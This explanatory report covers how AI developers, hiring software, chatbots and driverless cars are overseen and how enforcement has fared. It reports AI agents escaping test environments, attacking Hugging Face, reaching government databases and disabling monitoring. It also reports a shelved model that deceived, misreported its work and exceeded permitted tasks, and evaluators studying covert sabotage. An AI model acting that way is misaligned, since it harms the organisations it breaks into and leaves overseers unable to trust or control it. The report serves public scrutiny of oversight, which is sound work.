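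NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says the two organizations defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the information. Other testers have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

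In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, but their access is narrower than he promised.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
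| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
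| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors'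 teams.

Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers had ignored a failed safety test. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could not report the engineer's account. It could still tell readers that OpenAI had refused and how this limited its conclusions. Transluce cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

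thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Goodfire's independence is open to question for a different reason, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

Press accounts of the arrangements at both companies describe access and publication at length, but don't mention anyone who must respond to findings or a deadline for responding. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which relies on a committee of the company's own board to enforce fixes. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. However, bank supervisors can formally require a bank to fix a problem, although that power was not enough at Silicon Valley Bank.

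METR influences developers mainly by publishing its findings, which can at least get a developer to correct its own claims. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review (METR, 2026). Changing a model or a release plan would be much harder for a developer than changing a report. The embedded assessors will therefore face their first real test when they find a problem that the developer can fix only by delaying or withdrawing a product.

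### A model OpenAI held back

OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes delay a product because of its own findings. On 28 September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI shelved the model even though it had improved in other ways and gave up less often on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

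No overseer ordered OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company was under heavy outside pressure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. On the day of the announcement, AISI published simulations in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI may have acted purely on its own test results, but outsiders cannot rule out that the pressure made it apply its standards more strictly.

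Shelving the model kept its faults away from customers but did not remove them. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, so only tests of a later version could show whether the faults remained. Holding back a release also does not prevent accidents during internal tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### Which fixes become public

The published cases probably make developers look better at fixing problems than they are, because the developers chose most of the examples. The September 2025 posts by OpenAI and Anthropic cover only the work and repairs that each company chose to describe. OpenAI gives a repair time for only two of the flaws it mentions. A company has more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than one that took six months. When METR listed all its recommendations, including the ones OpenAI rejected, OpenAI had adopted about half.

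Some successful fixes also stay secret because describing a weakness can help attackers exploit it elsewhere, so the total number of fixes is probably higher than the public record shows, even if the share of problems fixed is lower.

An older study avoided this kind of selection because the researchers, not the companies, chose the products and repeated the test. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces in photographs as male or female. They published the results under the companies' names. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second test of the three products, from August 2018, and compared them with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The largest errors had been for darker-skinned women:

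| Company | Error rate in the first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions that made fewer errors, and all three did better than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. This suggests that public naming helped, but doesn't prove it. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results, so they might have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the named ones could have tuned their products to a test they knew the researchers might repeat.

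Testers of frontier models could copy the design by repeating the same attack on each developer's next model and publishing the results with the developers' names. They would have to keep the attack secret, but they could report how long an expert took to break each system. AISI has reported such times without naming the developers.

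## How well have rules on AI systems already in use been enforced?

Rules on hiring software, chatbots, facial recognition and driverless cars apply even to companies that have not agreed to let anyone test their products. Regulators have enforced some of these rules since about 2022, longer than any law aimed at frontier developers, but mostly in individual cases that are hard to compare. The best measure of enforcement comes from New York City's law on hiring software, because state auditors repeated the city's own checks and found far more possible violations.

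### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use AI or statistical software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment when hiring or promoting people in the city. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the software. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

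The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. Suppose it selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. The "impact ratio" for women is then 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer can comply while using badly biased software.

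*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an attempt to measure how many employers follow the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' work and asked the employers for corrections. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, with only 11 employers publishing both.

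These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, or its staff might not rely on the software's score enough for the law to apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had held back from using it for jobs in New York. The law had changed that company's behaviour, but outsiders could see only that it had not posted an audit.

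The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count employers that had complied but not those that had failed to, because nobody outside a company knows whether it needed an audit. The sample was also mostly employers that recruit Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old.

The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many products on the market fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients may have had a sound legal reason, because publishing a low ratio could help a rejected candidate win a discrimination case, which might cost far more than a fine from the city.

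### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

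The violations are only "potential", and the Comptroller's staff may have read the law more strictly than DCWP did. But DCWP probably did miss real problems, because it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Its review also covered only companies that had published something, so it would have missed any company that ignored the law entirely.

DCWP relied on complaints to find other violators but received few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's public hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Even a working hotline might receive few complaints, since candidates often cannot tell that software rejected them.

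A rough calculation suggests that the threat of a fine was weak. If a quarter of complaints reached DCWP, and it recognised one violation in 17, it would identify one in 68 of the violations that people complained about. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for a year at $547,500, assuming one violation every day. With a one in 68 chance of identification, the expected fine would be about $8,000, even if DCWP always imposed the maximum. The two rates come from different tests and the 17 violations are unconfirmed, so the true figure could be several times higher, but it would still be small for a large employer.

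*Null Compliance* says the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP relied on complaints partly by choice.

DCWP replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it worked mainly from complaints because its resources were limited. The shortage of resources may be real, but the lack of evidence is less persuasive, because an agency that receives few complaints and misses most potential violations would have little evidence even if violations were common.

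According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it might look at some. The audit may therefore improve how DCWP handles future cases without correcting the ones the auditors found.

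New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study and a public report on how automated employment tools affect employees. The study could reveal effects that the bias audits do not measure, but it would not correct a defective audit.

### Did the city correct its own use of AI?

The Comptroller had already audited the city's own use of AI, and has since checked what changed. The original audit, published in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled agencies including the police and the education department. It found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies had to report some of their AI tools each year but had no rules on how to use them.

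The Comptroller made three recommendations, and the follow-up of 27 August 2026 rated all of them "partially implemented", according to Smart Cities Dive. The city's implementation rate is therefore 0% if only full implementation counts, or 100% if partial implementation counts too.

The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. As of April 2026, it had not finished developing requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. For people whom a tool misjudges, these unfinished tasks matter more than a new committee. The city also lacked a complete inventory of its tools and a formal process for handling public concerns about them.

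Part of the difficulty is that the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. A city spokesperson pointed out that the March 2026 report listed a record number of tools. That number could reflect better reporting or wider use of AI, but neither would show that the list was complete.

A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability may provide a stronger check. Laws the City Council passed in 2025 require it to assess the tools that agencies use and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall told City & State in July that the budget included six positions for it, but by late August had announced nothing more about its work. More than three years after the period the first audit covered, the city had taken corrective action on every recommendation but had not completed any of them.

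### Fines that courts annul or companies do not pay

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, changed OpenAI's behaviour faster with a temporary ban than with a fine. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante issued an emergency ban ten days later. In April it suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take a set of measures, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

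On 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other things, it alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and lacked a system for checking users' ages. It also accused OpenAI of never running a campaign the Garante had ordered in April 2023, so the earlier enforcement was only partly successful.

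A court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court decided only that the Garante no longer had authority over the case, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles data across borders answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main EU office. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office in February 2024, nine months before the Garante reached its decision.

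The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. But PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who doubt that Ireland has authority over conduct that ended before February 2024. If they are right, no regulator may be able to punish the failure to report the breach. As of June 2026, the Garante could still take the case to Italy's supreme court.

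Christakis and Monga also warn that other companies could copy the sequence by launching a product across Europe, waiting for investigations to begin and then opening an office in the country whose regulator they prefer. This could move every unfinished case to that regulator. OpenAI does not seem to have planned it this way, since it incorporated the Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's ban.

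Courts have overturned much larger privacy fines. PPC Land cites an estimate that European regulators have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and that companies have overturned or are contesting about €2.8 billion of this, or nearly 40%. Regulators may yet win many of the contested cases. The privacy group noyb, which often files complaints against technology companies, calculated in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had announced. This is partly because appeals take a long time and companies generally do not pay while one is pending.

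Clearview AI, an American company, has largely ignored its European fines. It copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a search engine for faces, which it sells mainly to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total. The French authority also ordered Clearview to delete its data on people in France, then added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had sent no proof that it had done so. Clearview has no office in the EU, so the authorities have little to seize. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, hoping that the risk of personal liability would make the company's managers comply.

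Clearview did fight the British fine of £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned it in October 2023, ruling that the company's service to foreign police forces was outside the regulator's authority. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal. By then, three and a half years after the regulator imposed the fine, the two sides had mostly argued about whether it had the authority to do so.

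### The Grok investigations

The response to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was much faster. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. The results appeared publicly on X, so regulators could learn of them without a whistleblower or an audit.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

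X announced a correction two days after Ofcom began its investigation, before Ofcom could have finished it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and that threat may have helped. But X also faced national bans, bad publicity and angry politicians, and it is impossible to tell which of these pressures mattered most.

In the weeks after the announcement, journalists who tested Grok could still get it to make sexualised pictures of people who had not consented. A regulator could easily repeat their tests with the same requests after each update. Checking compliance would be much harder in the Italian case against OpenAI, where the central question was whether the company had a legal basis for using people's data in training, which no test of ChatGPT's answers could settle.

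### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Vehicle regulators have gone further in checking whether a repair worked. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order a manufacturer to recall its vehicles. The manufacturer can often fix recalled software by sending an update to the car, without a visit to a garage.

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In an investigation, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and sent out an update meant to keep drivers attentive.

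Four and a half months later, the agency opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update. It also notes that drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part. In tests with the driver-facing camera covered, the agency could not identify a difference in when warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

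The tests are better evidence than the crashes. Twenty crashes among 2 million cars could be an improvement, depending on how far people drove with Autopilot on and how many crashes would have happened without the update. A test that compares cars with and without the update avoids this problem, although this one covered only one way of defeating the system.

Tesla also has to report how many cars have received the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows the number rising from 1,821,966 in early 2024 to 2,007,492 by the end of 2025, or 98.8% of the recalled cars. Few recalls of physical products come close to that share. The form lists these cars as "remedied", but the figure measures only how many have the update, not whether it works.

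NHTSA closes some investigations without a recall. In April 2026 it closed one into a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the incidents were mostly slow collisions with no injuries, and that Tesla had sent out several software fixes. The agency said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect. In July it also closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). It had opened that investigation about four years earlier, in 2022.

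### Waymo's repeated repairs

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It can correct faults very quickly because it owns its cars. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of road. The company restricted where its cars could go in bad weather and updated all 3,791 of them that same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). But several of its quick fixes did not hold:

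| Fault | First corrective action | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Software update by 17 November 2025, recall in December | Most of the violations NHTSA was examining a year later came after the update |
| Entering flooded roads | Update on 20 April 2026, then a recall | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets |
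| Entering freeway construction zones | Pause in freeway rides in May 2026, recall in June | Three cars entered a closed construction zone on 5 November |

The school-bus case shows how evidence from outside the company can expose a failed repair. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 20 illegal passes by 5 December 2025, the last of them after Waymo said it had fixed the software. NHTSA opened a recall query on 9 November 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that by then Waymo had improved the software further and said it had received no citations since March.

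If Waymo's cars in Austin had kept breaking the law at the earlier rate, the school district there would probably have recorded about 20 more violations by November, even allowing for the summer holidays. If there have been none since March, as Waymo claims, that is fairly good evidence that the later changes worked. NHTSA can check the claim against the records of the school districts, which have no reason to protect the company. But NHTSA's query came 11 months after the recall, and during that time children were relying on a fix that had not fully worked.

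California acted faster on freeway driving. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, although nobody had been hurt and no collision had occurred. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every city where it had offered the service (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

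The department had first tried milder measures. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) notes that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions Waymo took after similar incidents in May. Waymo had resumed freeway rides in July and expanded its service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The department's escalation took about six months and is the kind that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

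The ban also requires Waymo to demonstrate that its corrective actions are effective, and that its cars recognise construction zones, before it can resume freeway rides. The DMV will review the evidence before it decides. OpenAI, by contrast, could keep operating ChatGPT in Italy while it fought the fine. As of 17 November 2026 the DMV had set no date for lifting the ban, so it was too early to know how demanding its review would be.

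### Why it is easier to check a car

Vehicle regulators have better data than most overseers of AI. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance and driverless systems, and most of the 20 crashes in the Tesla case came from those reports. Police, road workers and school districts also see what the cars do in public. Hiring software is harder to observe, because rejected applicants see almost nothing of how it assessed them and no city official receives a report when it makes a bad decision.

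Rules are also easier to enforce when people agree on what a working repair would look like. A self-driving car should stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and a regulator can check whether it does. New York's law sets no maximum level of bias for hiring software, so an inspector can confirm that an employer published an audit but has no standard for deciding whether the software needs repair.

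Finally, a recall continues after the company announces its fix. NHTSA keeps receiving figures on how many cars have the update, and it can reopen the matter if the fault returns. A privacy regulator that imposes a fine may spend years defending it in court, while the product it objected to changes several times. The regulator could write similar follow-up into its orders by requiring the company to report on the fix at set intervals and let someone repeat the original test.

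Even so, cars are unusually easy to check. A road-safety regulator can compare the same car model before and after an update, on the same kind of road, and a serious failure usually leaves a damaged vehicle or a witness. Chatbots are harder to check because a developer may change the model without announcing it, and users often see its mistakes in private. Grok was easier to check than most chatbots mainly because its pictures appeared on a public website.

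## What have US authorities done about frontier AI developers in 2026?

The most forceful US actions against frontier AI developers in 2026 relied on laws written for other purposes. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which withdrew two models and changed its safeguards. The department lifted the controls after 18 days. In November California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its AI agents, under a consumer protection law and public nuisance law. None of these laws sets a test for whether an AI developer has fixed its problem, whereas a vehicle regulator can retest a car after a repair.

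### The Hugging Face case

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about two and a half days. California sued four months after the company's first public account. The dates below come from the authorities' documents and from press reports, including KQED's article and Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face detects the attack and stops it |
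| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account that does not name OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI discloses that a different unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the website GitHub |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 10 August | A California official tells legislators that SB 53 did not require a report |
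| 20 August | Alabama issues a subpoena |
| August | METR publishes its investigation of the agents |
| September | California announces a formal investigation |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing such incidents |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena, which it announces the next day |
| By 2 November | Delaware serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

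California sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is fast compared with BIS's case against Seagate. But OpenAI had already moved from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to the GPT-6 series.

METR's August report gave the states an account from someone other than OpenAI. It counted about 1,200 agents on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, but it covered only 18 days of activity. California alleges that the trouble started earlier. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint alleges, for example, that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

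### Letters and subpoenas from other states

States other than California made the first formal demands. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), which led the group, says they asked OpenAI to preserve all relevant documents and to protect employees who reported harmful conduct. They also told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it was able to run them in a controlled way.

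*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. A letter from an attorney general cannot stop a test, so a state would have to persuade a court to make the company stop. California's vehicle regulator, by contrast, could back a similar demand on Waymo with a ban.

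Alabama followed the letter with a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on 24 August. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the subpoena made 16 requests under a single state consumer protection statute and gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer. One request was for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test.

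Alabama could use those names to find witnesses who know far more than OpenAI has published. The request could also discourage employees from raising concerns, the behaviour that the 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI to protect. An engineer who raised a concern with a manager may not have expected a state investigator to learn of it, and colleagues who hear about the subpoena may keep their own doubts to themselves. Alabama could have reduced this risk by asking for the concerns first and for names only where it needed to interview someone.

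The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, may also be investigating OpenAI and other developers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions press reports that the commission was likely to escalate a probe of them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. As of 16 November, California had sued only OpenAI.

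### Why California used general laws

SB 53 was of little use to the state because officials had already concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. California's Unfair Competition Law is much broader and covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

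California's case has the four elements of an audit finding. The criteria are OpenAI's own assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The condition is that hundreds of agents got out, and the effect is the attack. The state says the cause was a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The cause will probably be the hardest element to prove, because a judge can compare OpenAI's public statements with its logs, but people inside the company may honestly disagree about its culture. Even if the state is right about that, a judge would still need to know which practices to change.

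California also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, which under state law must affect a community or a considerable number of people. Hugging Face is only one company, so the state argues more broadly that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of the tests. OpenAI could reply that testing a model's hacking ability before release protects the public, and that a single serious attack does not establish a danger to everyone.

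The state supports its wider argument with the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to it. The public does not know how serious most of them were, but the state describes a few that were clearly serious. In one, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In others, agents reached foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If most of the rest were brief and harmless, the total would be a better measure of how carefully OpenAI counts incidents than of the danger to the public.

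The lawsuit may also get California information that its subpoenas did not, because a judge can decide what OpenAI must hand over. The state accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and of refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with the attorney general, according to Broadband Breakfast. These accounts could both be accurate, since a company can publish a lot about some incidents while withholding a full list. California sued only 47 days after its subpoena of 30 September.

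### How much could OpenAI have to pay?

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it return any money or property it acquired through unfair competition, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose civil penalties. IBTimes UK reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The state names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and has kept the option of adding more.

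If each of the 80 losses of control is one violation, the penalty for one defendant is:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

A company with annual revenue of $500 million, just enough to count as a large developer under SB 53, takes in that much in about three and a half hours. But a court could count violations differently. For example, Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions during the attack, and the state might argue that each was a separate intrusion.

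| What counts as one violation | Violations | One defendant pays | Two defendants pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each automated action in that attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| Each person misled about safety (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

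The last method has some precedent. In 1973, in a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted violations of a similar false-advertising law by the number of people who had received the false statements. The largest penalties therefore depend on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, and the state would have to show how many people OpenAI's statements reached. Counting agents or actions seems harder to justify, since OpenAI made one decision to run the test and the agents multiplied its consequences.

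Other laws set higher penalties. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaches of its own requirements. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 1 June over the safety of ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida also named Altman as a defendant, which could give him a more personal reason to settle.

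Taking away profits could cost OpenAI far more than the $200,000 penalty for 80 violations, but California would have to connect the profits to the misconduct. The attack itself earned OpenAI nothing, but the state might argue that OpenAI saved money by skipping safeguards, or that unsafe testing helped it release a profitable model sooner. If a model earned $1 billion and the court attributed 1% of that to unsafe testing, OpenAI would lose $10 million, or 50 times the penalty.

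A court order to change how OpenAI works would matter most for safety. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that such an order would require the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI already had monitoring and a test environment it believed was isolated, so an order worded that way could allow it to continue much as before. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A useful order would have to specify how quickly a person must be told that a model has escaped, and who outside OpenAI may check.

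California could seek a settlement that includes audits and a suspended penalty, like those BIS obtained from Seagate. A settlement would probably come sooner than a judgment.

### What OpenAI changed before any order

OpenAI began to change its practices well before California sued. It restricted access to the research model involved and brought in outside security experts, according to TheWrap. By late August it had halted some model training and was strengthening its testing and monitoring, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI also promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and much more spending on stopping misbehaviour quickly.

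OpenAI also searched its records for other incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in late September the company disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had notified the organisations affected. Under the disclosure framework of 16 September, it committed to lean towards publishing incidents even when it was unsure of their significance, which goes further than SB 53 requires.

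These are corrective actions, but outsiders have little evidence on whether they worked. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's patches to its monitoring. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its internal agents could disable monitoring, which suggests that it was looking for problems but that its changes up to then were not enough.

It is also unclear how much credit the states deserve for these changes. OpenAI announced many of them after the letter of 3 August and before California's subpoena. It also had other strong reasons to act, since its agents had attacked another company and broken into OpenAI's own systems. The letter may have made the changes faster or broader, but its effect cannot be separated, on the available record, from those of embarrassment and self-interest.

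In its reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI did not deny having a problem, and its spokesperson said it took misaligned behaviour seriously, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Its objection that California had singled it out is partly about fairness and would not refute the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own tests.

### The 2025 agreements

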